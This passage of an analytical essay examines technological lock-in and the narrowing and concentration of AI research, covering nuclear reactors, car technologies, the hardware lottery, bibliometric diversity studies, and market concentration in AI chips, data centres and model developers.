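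In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) attributes the dominance of light water reactors to increasing returns. The US Navy adopted the technology early and developed it heavily for submarines, which need compact reactors, while electricity companies mainly need cheap ones. This gave light water a lead that rival civilian designs never closed, even though Cowan describes it as the inferior technology.

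*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Department of Energy, gives a more favourable account of light water reactors. It reports that the Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency in charge of nuclear power, built experimental reactors of several types and then subsidised demonstration plants, and that light water proved the most economical and reliable in both. After the alternatives failed in the second round of demonstrations, the commission put most of its effort into light water.

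Both accounts could be true. The Navy had already paid for years of work on light-water reactors before the civilian tests, so their success in those tests doesn't show how other designs would have done with the same investment. This resembles Arthur's example in which the technology with more potential loses because nobody has developed it yet.

The choices that followed seem less careful. In 1963, General Electric began to sell complete plants at a fixed price, and Westinghouse followed. The two companies lost heavily on the 14 plants they sold this way, but other buyers concluded from the low prices that nuclear power was cheap. According to Gillespie and colleagues, electricity companies had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity by the time the first full-scale commercial plants opened. These buyers had almost no evidence of what a plant would cost to build or run.

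Costs then rose with experience, although under increasing returns they should have fallen. Plants completed after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones. Gillespie and colleagues list several likely causes, including larger and more complex designs, new safety rules and inexperienced buyers. Most of these would have affected a rival design too, and the rival would also have lacked an operating record. American companies responded by no longer ordering reactors rather than switching to a different design.

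Light-water reactors still dominate. Canada built a fleet of heavy-water reactors, so at least one alternative worked on a commercial scale, though it might not have been cheaper for the United States.

### Petrol and electric cars

In 1900, steam, electric and petrol cars all sold in substantial numbers in the United States. Electric cars were quiet and easy to start, but their lead-acid batteries were heavy and gave them a short range. Drivers of petrol cars had to start the engine with a hand crank, which could break an arm.

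Petrol cars came to dominate through several developments, none of which was decisive alone. Ford's Model T, introduced in 1908, made petrol cars cheap, and a few years later the electric starter removed the need for a hand crank. As filling stations, mechanics and factories came to specialise in petrol engines, it became harder for any other kind of car to compete.

For someone who wanted to drive long distances in 1920, the petrol car was probably the better product. Klinger and colleagues call the alternatives, steam and electricity, "environmentally friendlier", though an electric car of that period would often have run on power from coal. Most of the harm from exhaust fumes fell on people other than the driver, so buyers would have had little reason to pay for cleaner air even if the alternatives had been as easy to refuel. Lock-in therefore explains only part of the outcome.

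This lock-in is ending. Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in the early 1990s for portable electronics, and manufacturers improved them until they were good enough for cars. Governments helped with subsidies and emissions rules. By 2024, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric, counting plug-in hybrids. Electric cars might have spread sooner if carmakers had invested heavily in batteries from the start, but the lithium-ion cell also depended on chemistry that nobody understood in 1910.

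### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, describes a similar case in AI. A research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example of an idea that lost is the neural network.

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic programs. The main ingredients of modern neural networks appeared during the same period or soon after. One was backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight in a network to reduce its error. Hooker dates it to 1963, and other researchers later reinvented it twice. By 1989, researchers had combined it with a type of network suited to images, but the field did not widely accept deep neural networks as promising until the 2010s.

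Hooker attributes much of the delay to computer chips. Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplication, in which a computer multiplies and adds large grids of numbers. Many of these calculations are independent, so a suitable chip can do thousands at once. The general-purpose processors of the time handled instructions mostly one after another and fetched data through a single narrow channel, which made deep networks impractical to train. The standard AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also favoured the symbolic approach, since they were designed for logic and were awkward for neural networks.

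In essays from the early 1980s, some researchers argued that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware, and several groups built parallel machines. Most of those machines suited logic programs better than neural networks, and the few chips made for neural networks had too few customers to fund new versions.

The solution came from graphics chips made for video games. To draw a scene, a computer repeats the same simple calculations for huge numbers of points, so these chips do many of them at once. In the 2000s, researchers found that the chips could also train neural networks. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later another team solved the same problem with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

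It is harder to say how much of the delay was avoidable. The chips of 1989 were badly suited to neural networks, but they were also very slow. Even a perfect neural-network chip from that year would have been far slower than a graphics card from 2012, and researchers could not yet get large numbers of training photographs from the internet. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

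### Chips built for today's models

Neural networks now benefit from the hardware lottery because companies design chips specifically for matrix multiplication. Yazdanbakhsh (2025) reports in *Beyond Moore's Law* that Google's Tensor Processing Unit did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks as the hardware it was compared with.

A simple calculation shows how this could disadvantage other methods. Suppose that two methods take equally long on an ordinary processor. Method A spends 98% of that time on matrix multiplication and method B spends 50%. A new chip does matrix multiplication 50 times faster and everything else at the old speed. As a share of the original time, they now take

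A: 0.02 + 0.98 / 50 ≈ 0.04

B: 0.50 + 0.50 / 50 = 0.51

Method A is now about 25 times faster than before, and method B only about twice as fast. B now takes nearly 13 times as long as A, so a researcher with a fixed budget can run far fewer experiments with it, even though B has not become any worse.

Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on graphics chips and Google's specialised chips, because they rely on operations that those chips don't handle well. Testing them at scale therefore cost researchers more than testing the standard design, though capsule networks might not have proved better anyway.

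Designing a chip for a method with few users is a big risk. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and says that it must stay useful for more than three years to pay off. Manufacturers therefore prefer methods that already have many users, which is sensible if those methods will last. This choice has worked so far, as neural networks have improved enormously since 2020, when Hooker doubted that making them ever larger would keep delivering good returns.

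Yazdanbakhsh, a researcher at Google DeepMind, extends the argument to co-design, in which engineers develop chips and AI models together. He thinks this speeds up progress on methods that already work but could sideline others, such as text diffusion, which produces a whole passage by repeatedly refining it instead of writing one word after another. Text diffusion is a fairly mild example because its models usually use transformers too, so they can run on much the same chips. A method that made little use of matrix multiplication would face a much greater disadvantage.

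His main remedy is to build more flexible chips, even if they are somewhat less efficient. He also wants shorter design cycles, so that chips can follow new ideas within months, and more publication of negative results. A company that sells computing power by the hour has little reason to accept lower efficiency on its own, because most of the benefit would go to researchers whose methods have no market yet.

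### The software engineering lottery

Schieferdecker (2026) similarly argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that the skills, tools and code organisations already have help determine which kinds of software-writing AI agents succeed. She calls this the "software engineering lottery". An agent that fits existing development tools can spread even if a different design would write better programs.

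Schieferdecker also describes "software production lock-in", in which a company might adapt its instructions, tests, stored knowledge and working habits to one provider's agents. The company could own all of its finished software and still find it expensive to change how it develops new software. She supports this by analogy with cloud computing, where proprietary interfaces make it difficult to leave a provider, but she does not measure the cost of switching between coding agents.

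The same agents could also weaken lock-in. Hooker complained that people were discouraged from trying unusual chips because programming them was slow and painful. If an agent can do that work in an afternoon, or translate a company's tools for a rival provider, switching becomes easier. Schieferdecker herself expects the cost of producing software to fall. It is unclear whether agents will weaken lock-in more than they strengthen it.

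### A delayed path that won

Critics and defenders of the current AI paradigm can both cite the history of neural networks. Despite their promise, neural networks spent decades on the margins, partly because the standard tools suited a rival approach. But the rival's advantages did not last, and neural networks later took over the field. A technology can therefore dominate for a generation without being permanently locked in.

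Neural networks and electric cars each returned with the help of a component that other industries had paid for. This is encouraging because an alternative doesn't always need its own funding for hardware, but such a return also depends on luck. Somebody must still be working on the alternative when the component arrives, as a few researchers were with neural networks.

Neural network researchers needed very little money to show that their approach worked. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two gaming graphics cards. Few organisations could afford to test a rival to today's leading models at full size, so it may be harder for the next neglected approach to recover.

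The story of backpropagation's long wait is also easy to overuse. Klinger and colleagues begin their paper with the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, who takes inspiration from it and says that his own work "might take another couple decades". He may be right, but supporters of a method that will never work could say the same.

### The limits of case studies

Historians chose these cases because they suspected lock-in, so the cases can't show how common it is. David accepted this and called his story "simply illustrative". Opponents can also choose cases that suit their argument. *Reason* lists technologies that lost their lead, such as mainframe computers, which gave way to personal computers, and DOS, which gave way to Windows. To estimate how often inferior technologies win, researchers would need a list of contests chosen without regard to outcome, including those whose losing technologies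 nobody now remembers.

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter knows which product is better. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes work by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who in 2009 tested whether people in laboratory markets would stay with an inferior product and found no cases where they did. This counts against the idea that markets easily get stuck, but people in a laboratory have not spent years learning a skill or invested billions of dollars in a factory.

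Historians also cannot compare American light-water reactors with a rival that had the Navy's support, or today's neural networks with symbolic programs that had received the same investment, because those alternatives never existed. Keyboards should be the easiest technology to compare, since researchers can train two groups of typists for a few months and measure their speeds, but economists still spent years arguing over a trial of 32 people that the inventor of one of the keyboards had probably run.

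## Whether AI research has become less diverse

Scientific papers are a fuller record of research than a handful of famous technologies, because they include many unsuccessful ideas. Several teams have sorted hundreds of thousands of AI papers by topic to see whether the field has narrowed. Their results mostly suggest that it has, but they differ on when the narrowing began, and some of it may reflect a change in how researchers write.

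### Measuring diversity

Thematic diversity has three parts. Variety is the number of topics, balance is how evenly papers divide among them, and disparity is how much the topics differ. A field with 100 topics has low balance if 95% of its papers are on one of them, and low disparity if all 100 are slightly different ways to classify photographs.

The Rao-Stirling index combines all three in a single score:

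D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of papers on topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two topics, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). The sum runs over all pairs of different topics and counts each pair in both orders. The result is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random.

Suppose a field has three unrelated topics with 50%, 30% and 20% of the papers. Its score is

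2 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.62.

The score falls if one topic takes over, and also if two of the topics are close:

| Shares of the three topics | Distances | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | All 1 | 0.62 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | All 1 | 0.34 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.2 between the two largest, otherwise 1 | 0.38 |

Including distances also makes the score depend less on how finely an analyst divides the field. Merging the two close topics in the last row would give shares of 80% and 20% and lower the score only from 0.38 to 0.32. With every distance set to 1, the same merger would lower the score from 0.62 to 0.32.

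These measures count topics, not methods. Translation, speech recognition and medical imaging are three topics, but researchers may use transformers for all of them. Topics can therefore become more diverse while methods become less so.

### AI papers up to 2020

Klinger and colleagues measured the diversity of AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. They downloaded all 1.84 million articles posted there up to August 2020. To find the ones about AI, they started with four categories devoted to AI and machine learning, which held just under 89,000 papers. They then identified terms that were unusually common in those papers and added papers from other categories that used those terms heavily.

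An algorithm called a topic model grouped words that tended to appear in the same abstracts, such as "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare". The model produced 750 groups, and Klinger and colleagues discarded 193 that were too common or too vague to be useful. They treated the rest as topics, and counted two topics as close if they often appeared in the same papers.

They then used three measures of diversity, each calculated in three ways. One was the Rao-Stirling index, and another measured balance alone. The third, which the economist Martin Weitzman devised for ecology, arranges the topics in a family tree and adds up the lengths of its branches, regardless of how many papers each topic has. If one of three unrelated topics grew to 98% of a field and the other two kept 1% each, Weitzman's measure would stay the same, while the Rao-Stirling index would drop to 0.04.

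Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly before levelling off. One version fell in 2020, perhaps only because the data for that year was incomplete. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different topic model, with a broader definition of AI papers, and with an equal number of papers from each year. The results were broadly similar, though diversity declined at the end of the period in some of these analyses.

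This is good evidence that diversity stopped rising, but much weaker evidence that it fell. Klinger and colleagues also rescaled each series relative to its own average and spread, so their graphs show when diversity changed but not by how much.

The rise after 2012 is also compatible with the spread of a single method. Topics in computer vision and language grew quickly as researchers applied deep learning to them, while topics associated with symbolic AI lost ground. This would have pleased someone who wanted AI researchers to work on many problems more than someone who wanted them to pursue several distinct approaches.

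*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) divided 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. It measured the inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all topics are the same size and approaches 1 if a single topic has nearly all the papers. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then began to rise, so balance started to worsen at a time when, according to Klinger and colleagues, it was improving.

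Zhou and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the earlier one, but the two agree at most about the last few years. They may differ because they are based on different papers. Journals published a lot of work on older subjects such as fuzzy logic and expert systems, which deep learning later overshadowed. ArXiv had few AI papers before 2012, so part of the rise in diversity there may have come from new groups of researchers joining the site.

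### Companies and elite universities

Companies have commercial reasons to focus on whatever pays off soonest. To test whether their research was narrower, Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 recent AI papers that involved a company and 1,000 that did not. The company papers were less diverse on all nine versions of the measures. They concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and the efficient use of graphics chips. The other papers more often dealt with medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

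That comparison pools all companies, so it doesn't show whether a typical company is narrower than a university that publishes as much. To test this, Klinger and colleagues ran 18 regressions on 188 organisations, using data from 2018 to 2020 and allowing for the number of papers each one published. Companies came out as less diverse in 15 of them. But only five of the 18 estimates had a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of at least about 2 in size, the usual threshold for treating a result as unlikely to be due to chance. The published table marks all 18 as at least weakly significant, including one with a t-value of 0.15, which must be a mistake.

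Three of the five came from regressions that also included a separate baseline level of diversity for each organisation. These are hard to interpret because an organisation that is a company in 2018 is still a company in 2020, so its baseline already includes the effect of being a company. The evidence that individual companies do narrower research is therefore weak, although company research as a whole was clearly narrower.

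Organisations also tended, if anything, to become slightly more diverse over those three years. This can happen while the diversity of the whole field stagnates, if they all expand into the same topics, as when every university adds a language-model group.

Some elite American universities were among the organisations with the narrowest research. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were in the same group as Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. Those four were also among the five universities that worked most with companies. Some smaller universities in other countries had broader research, so giving more computing power to the most famous academic laboratories might do little for diversity.

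Companies could have influenced the universities, but the same pattern would appear if both hired people with similar interests. The two groups also overlapped heavily, since about 60% of company papers had a university co-author. Papers that involved a company received about twice as many citations as others, even after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic and year of publication. That could be because companies steer the field or because they hire good researchers. A better test would check whether individual researchers' topics narrowed after they began working with a company. Klinger and colleagues recommend this kind of study but did not do one.

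### Computer science from 2015 to 2025

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, about 440,000 of them in computer science. They compared papers directly, without sorting them into topics, by recording how often each paper used each of several million terms, most of them scientific. They then calculated the distance between the two papers in each of 100,000 random pairs from each year. The distance is 0 if both papers use the same terms in the same proportions, and 1 if they share no terms.

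In computer science, the average distance fell by 0.016 over the decade, in almost a straight line. The fall began well before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and it slowed slightly after 2021. The average distance hardly changed in mathematics and physics.

Two random papers have so little in common that the average distance between them is normally about 0.98. If 4% of the terms in two papers match exactly and the rest do not overlap at all, the distance is the square root of 0.96, or 0.98. If 7% match, it is 0.964. The fall of 0.016 in computer science is therefore roughly equivalent to an increase in shared terms from 4% to 7%.

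Bekkerman and colleagues conclude that computer science has become more concentrated on deep learning and generative AI. Between 2015 and 2025, "deep learning" rose from 152nd to 31st in the ranking of most common terms and "language model" rose from 970th to 28th, while "data mining" fell from 85th to 239th.

Some of the other terms that rose were names that appear mostly in reference lists and page footers. "Neural Information Processing Systems", a conference, went from 107th place to 15th, and "Association for Computational Linguistics" went from 519th to 86th. The average reference list in computer science nearly doubled in length over the decade, from 682 words to 1,261. More papers also adopted the same sequence of sections. Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard phrases of this kind from biomedical papers but not from computer science papers, so part of the fall may reflect formatting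 and citation habits. These habits can't explain all of it, since "large language models" went from outside the top 1,000 to 21st.

Even technical terms can make papers look more alike than they are. "Learning rate", which rose from 249th place to 46th, is a setting that controls how much a network's weights change at each step of training. A paper on crop disease and one on protein structure will both report it if their authors trained neural networks, even though the papers address different questions and may reach unrelated conclusions. Comparing terms can also make papers look less alike than they are, as when researchers in different fields invent the same technique under different names.

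Another complication is that computer science includes much more than AI. If AI papers grew from 40% to 80% of the field, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would quadruple, from 16% to 64%. The average distance between papers would probably fall even if AI research were as varied as before. The decline may therefore reflect AI's growing share of computer science more than a loss of variety within AI.

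### The rise of language models at AI conferences

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) avoids that complication by looking only at AI. It uses keywords extracted from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". By 2025 the number was 3,720, about 19% of that year's papers. The number of papers on diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, grew from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

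The effect was strongest at ACL, the main conference on language processing. Its five largest topics took a growing share of papers throughout the period, while research on older tasks, such as working out which meaning a word has in a sentence, stagnated or declined. NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences, changed less. Language models became its biggest topic, but established subjects such as optimisation still accounted for many papers.

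*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast across 77 computer science conferences. By 2024, language models featured in more than 60% of papers at the main conferences on language, but only about 20% at those on machine learning and about 10% at those on computer vision. They rarely appeared in theoretical computer science papers.

These studies count papers but don't calculate an index of diversity. A topic can also lose share without losing researchers. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic whose share fell from 4% to 0.5% would still have had about as many papers (98 in 2017 and 99 in 2025). If a research path needs a critical mass of people, as Kortum suggests, the number of papers matters more than the share.

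Some topics seem to have shrunk in absolute terms. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares papers from 2019–2021 with those from 2022–2024 and lists classical statistical inference, the theory of fairness, and graph learning among the steepest declines. Yet Khanbayov and Kurban found steady growth in graph neural networks, which are a large part of graph learning. The two studies cover different sets of papers and define topics differently, a reason not to rely on any single list of declining subjects.

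AI researchers also change topics quickly. Language models went from a minor subject at these conferences to the largest one in about three years, so a topic's dominance today is weak evidence that it will last. But researchers can change topics often and still be locked in to one paradigm. The subjects that Khanbayov and Kurban expect to grow next, such as AI agents and systems that reason for longer before answering, mostly build on the same large neural networks.

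### The effect of AI on other sciences

If scientists in other fields all use the same AI methods, research in those fields could narrow too. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

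To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each discipline, they took random samples of 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that did not, and measured the distance from each sample's center to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI.

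The 4.63% figure comes from comparing papers that used AI with papers that didn't. The University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, announced it as a reduction in the topics that scientists study overall, which the comparison doesn't show. Papers that used AI made up only 0.75% of the total, far too few to have narrowed all of science by that much. Hao and colleagues did not measure whether any discipline covered a narrower range of topics than it had before AI arrived, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

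Papers that share a method may also cover a narrower range of topics, whatever the method is. Papers that all used electron microscopes, for example, would probably cover a narrower range than a random collection of the same size. Comparing AI with other popular research tools would help show whether 4.63% is unusual.

Hao and colleagues do have evidence for one explanation that is more specific to AI. Scientists used AI disproportionately on subjects with plenty of data, whereas a subject's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference. Hao and colleagues worry that researchers will neglect questions with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena. They also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper, which may mean that more people are working on the same problem without building on each other's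 results. However, the papers that cited a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited a non-AI paper.

In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) support the main finding with a different method. They classified 227 million scholarly works, including books and dissertations, and found that research using AI was concentrated on fewer topics than research using other methods. This too is a comparison between groups, so it also can't establish that AI caused the difference.

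*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture, linking the use of AI to more novel research and more citations. The benefits depend on how scientists use AI, and seem greatest when they adapt it to the needs of their own field. These findings are consistent with those of Hao and colleagues on diversity, because papers from the same period can all differ from earlier work and still closely resemble one another.

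### The dispute over biomedical research

Bekkerman and colleagues are more sceptical that AI has changed science as a whole, although their data at first seemed to show that it had. The distance between papers in the health and life sciences fell faster after 2022, as language models came into wide use.

Most of the decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 common phrases. Biomedical journals had increasingly adopted standard statements about licences, conflicts of interest, data availability and author contributions, so two papers on unrelated diseases could share dozens of phrases that had nothing to do with either disease.

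Choosing phrases for the filter required some judgement. The list includes "statistical analysis" and "experimental design", which can be part of the research itself, so the filter may have hidden some real convergence. It may also have missed other standard phrases. Even after filtering, health papers seemed to converge slightly faster after 2022, but this depended entirely on the figure for 2025. Bekkerman and colleagues say they can't rule out a faster decline, because they have only three years of data since ChatGPT's release.

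They and Hao and colleagues could both be right, since they measured different things. The table gives the likely effect of three changes on the measures that these studies use:

| Change in a field | Rao-Stirling index | Average distance between texts | Distance to the farthest paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of five equal topics grows to 60% of papers | Falls | Falls | Changes little |
| Every journal requires the same standard statements | Changes little | Falls | Changes little |
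| The most unusual topic, always a small one, dies out | Changes little | Changes little | Falls |

The standard statements have little effect on the first and last measures because those studies used titles and abstracts, while Bekkerman and colleagues used the full text.

An average over all papers is also a poor way to detect narrowness in a small group of them. Castro-Torres and colleagues estimate that 4.4% of the life-science works that reported a research method in 2024 used AI. If two such works were picked at random, the chance that both used AI would be only about 1 in 500, so even if AI papers were all very similar, they would barely affect the average. The average would change much more in response to something that affected most papers, such as scientists everywhere asking the same chatbot what to study next.

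### What publications leave out

All these studies give each paper the same weight, whatever the research cost. Suppose 90 projects cost $100,000 each, ten cost $100 million each, and every project produces one paper. The ten expensive projects account for a tenth of the papers but more than 99% of the spending. If those ten all scale up the same kind of model, spending is far more concentrated than publications. Spending is also more relevant than paper counts to the claim that the dominant approach takes resources from its rivals.

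Companies also choose what to publish. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their data may exclude results that companies kept private, and they expect the missing work to be mostly applied. Secrecy can also distort comparisons over time. Xia and colleagues found that Google ranked first or second for papers on language models every year from 2019 to 2023, and that by 2024 universities such as Tsinghua had overtaken the big technology companies. They interpret this as universities growing stronger, but the change in paper counts could equally result from companies publishing less of what they knew.

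Companies' unpublished research might be narrower than published research if most of it consists of small improvements to the next large model, or broader if much of the spending on experiments goes to unusual designs. Outsiders don't know how much of the spending does. They also can't tell from the published record whether a company tested a method at great expense and abandoned it, or whether nobody tried it.

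## How few organisations build advanced AI

Computing power is a better guide than papers to where AI developers spend their money. Some companies design and make chips, others install them in data centres, and others use them to train models and run products. Each layer has its own leading companies, and some layers are far more concentrated than others.

### Chips

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. By the end of 2025, it had sold about half of all AI chips, and those chips provided over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

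Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Voronoi, a data graphics website, publishes figures for the computing power that five chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The figures are in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

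| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 4,290 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 8 |

The last column adds up to an HHI of about 4,800, nearly as high as in a market with two equal firms. Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly for their own data centres, so companies buying chips had even less choice. The other three designers alone would have an HHI of about 8,000.

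Google's share may have grown since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's chips doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Google is also no longer the only buyer, as Anthropic planned to buy many of them this year.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Three companies make most of the specialised memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the finest features. A new chip designer competing with Nvidia would therefore probably depend on the same factories.

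### Data centres

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. If the other three had equal shares of about 12% each, the five would contribute about 1,160 to the HHI, and many small owners would add little. Ownership is therefore much less concentrated than chip design, though all five companies are American.

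These figures are estimates. They leave out chips smuggled into China and count some jointly owned data centres as having one owner. They also compare chips by peak speed, which can differ from performance in practice.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Some of the companies they rent from are also their competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops rival models. An owner could in principle refuse to rent a competitor the chips it needs to expand, but so far owners have preferred the rental income. In 2026, Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic.

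### Training the strongest models

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and running their models. The table lists these estimates alongside the developers' best scores on Arena, which ranks models using people's votes on which model's answer is better. The scores come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

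| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Arena score, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1,481 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1,494 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1,503 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 1,335 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1,495 |

The difference between two models' Arena scores predicts the share of votes each would win against the other. With the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, the higher-rated model should win about 53% of the time. In early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 76%. The best companies have therefore become much harder to tell apart, at least for people who vote on chatbot answers. The ranking may partly reflect how companies tune their models to Arena, and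 it is a weak test of long programming or research tasks.

Companies with more computing power did not reliably score higher. Meta used more than xAI but scored 160 points lower. It also scored below the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which probably had less computing power than any of the five. This may be partly because Meta had released few competitive models since early 2025.

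Together, the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were running at the time, which would give the five a share of 38%. Most AI chips were therefore doing something other than training or running the largest models, which matters for the claim that those models crowd out everything else. But the other chips were also in use, so they were not available to researchers who want to try a different method. Much of their work also uses transformers, including the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Instagram.

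The share of the leading companies could also rise quickly. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, and after five years it is

20% × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 84%.

This illustration is not a forecast. Once the leading companies used most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their capacity only if the industry's capital spending more than doubled every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks it could grow that fast only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

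### Companies and universities

Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models released in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Universities still write most of the papers.

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected papers from arXiv's main AI category and used a language model to classify the authors' employers. The number of papers rose from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. Among those they could classify, the division between universities and companies barely changed:

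| Authors | 2021 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universities only | 62% | 65% |
| Companies only | 9% | 9% |
| Both | 30% | 26% |

About a third of the papers had no clear affiliation. For each year, Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand and found that most came from universities. In the 2025 sample, 62% came from universities alone and 30% from collaborations between universities and companies. If that sample is representative, about 36% of all papers in 2025 had an author from a company, almost the same as in 2021.

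Companies have not driven universities out of AI research, but a university group can write many papers without training a large model. Some of those papers will be about models that companies built.

Maganur and Kejriwal also argue that collaboration between universities and companies is "suppressed", because fewer papers have authors from both than would be expected if authors teamed up at random. If 80% of authors worked at universities and 20% at companies, a random team of five would include both with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵, or about 67%. If only 27% of five-author papers were mixed, the index of collaboration, which is the actual share divided by the expected share, would be 0.27 / 0.67 ≈ 0.4.

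A score below 1 is unsurprising, since people mostly write papers with colleagues. Two university departments in the same city would probably also score below 1. The score would be better evidence about the cost of AI if Maganur and Kejriwal had compared it with the score for a cheaper field, or for AI before large models became so expensive.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the strongest force against concentration, because a company or university can run and adapt one without paying to train it. Stanford HAI's figures show how the gap between the best open and closed models on Arena has changed:

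| Date | Lead of the best closed model | Expected share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | 174 points | 73% |
| August 2024 | 7 points | 51% |
| March 2026 | 49 points | 57% |

The best open model in May 2023 was Vicuna, which university researchers made by further training a model from Meta. Meta, Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba later released leading open models, and by March 2026 the best came from Z.ai, another Chinese company. The leader in open models has changed more often than the leader in chips.

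Open models have stayed fairly close to the frontier on harder tests too. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open model was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less in 2025. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a commercial advantage without continually improving its models.

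New open models are also coming from outside China. The Next Web reported that Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost.

But releasing a model's weights gives other people control over only part of its development. They can change its behaviour, but the original developer has already chosen the architecture and training data. They also depend on somebody paying for the next model. A large company might release open models only as long as doing so hurts its competitors or attracts customers to its cloud service.

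### Applications

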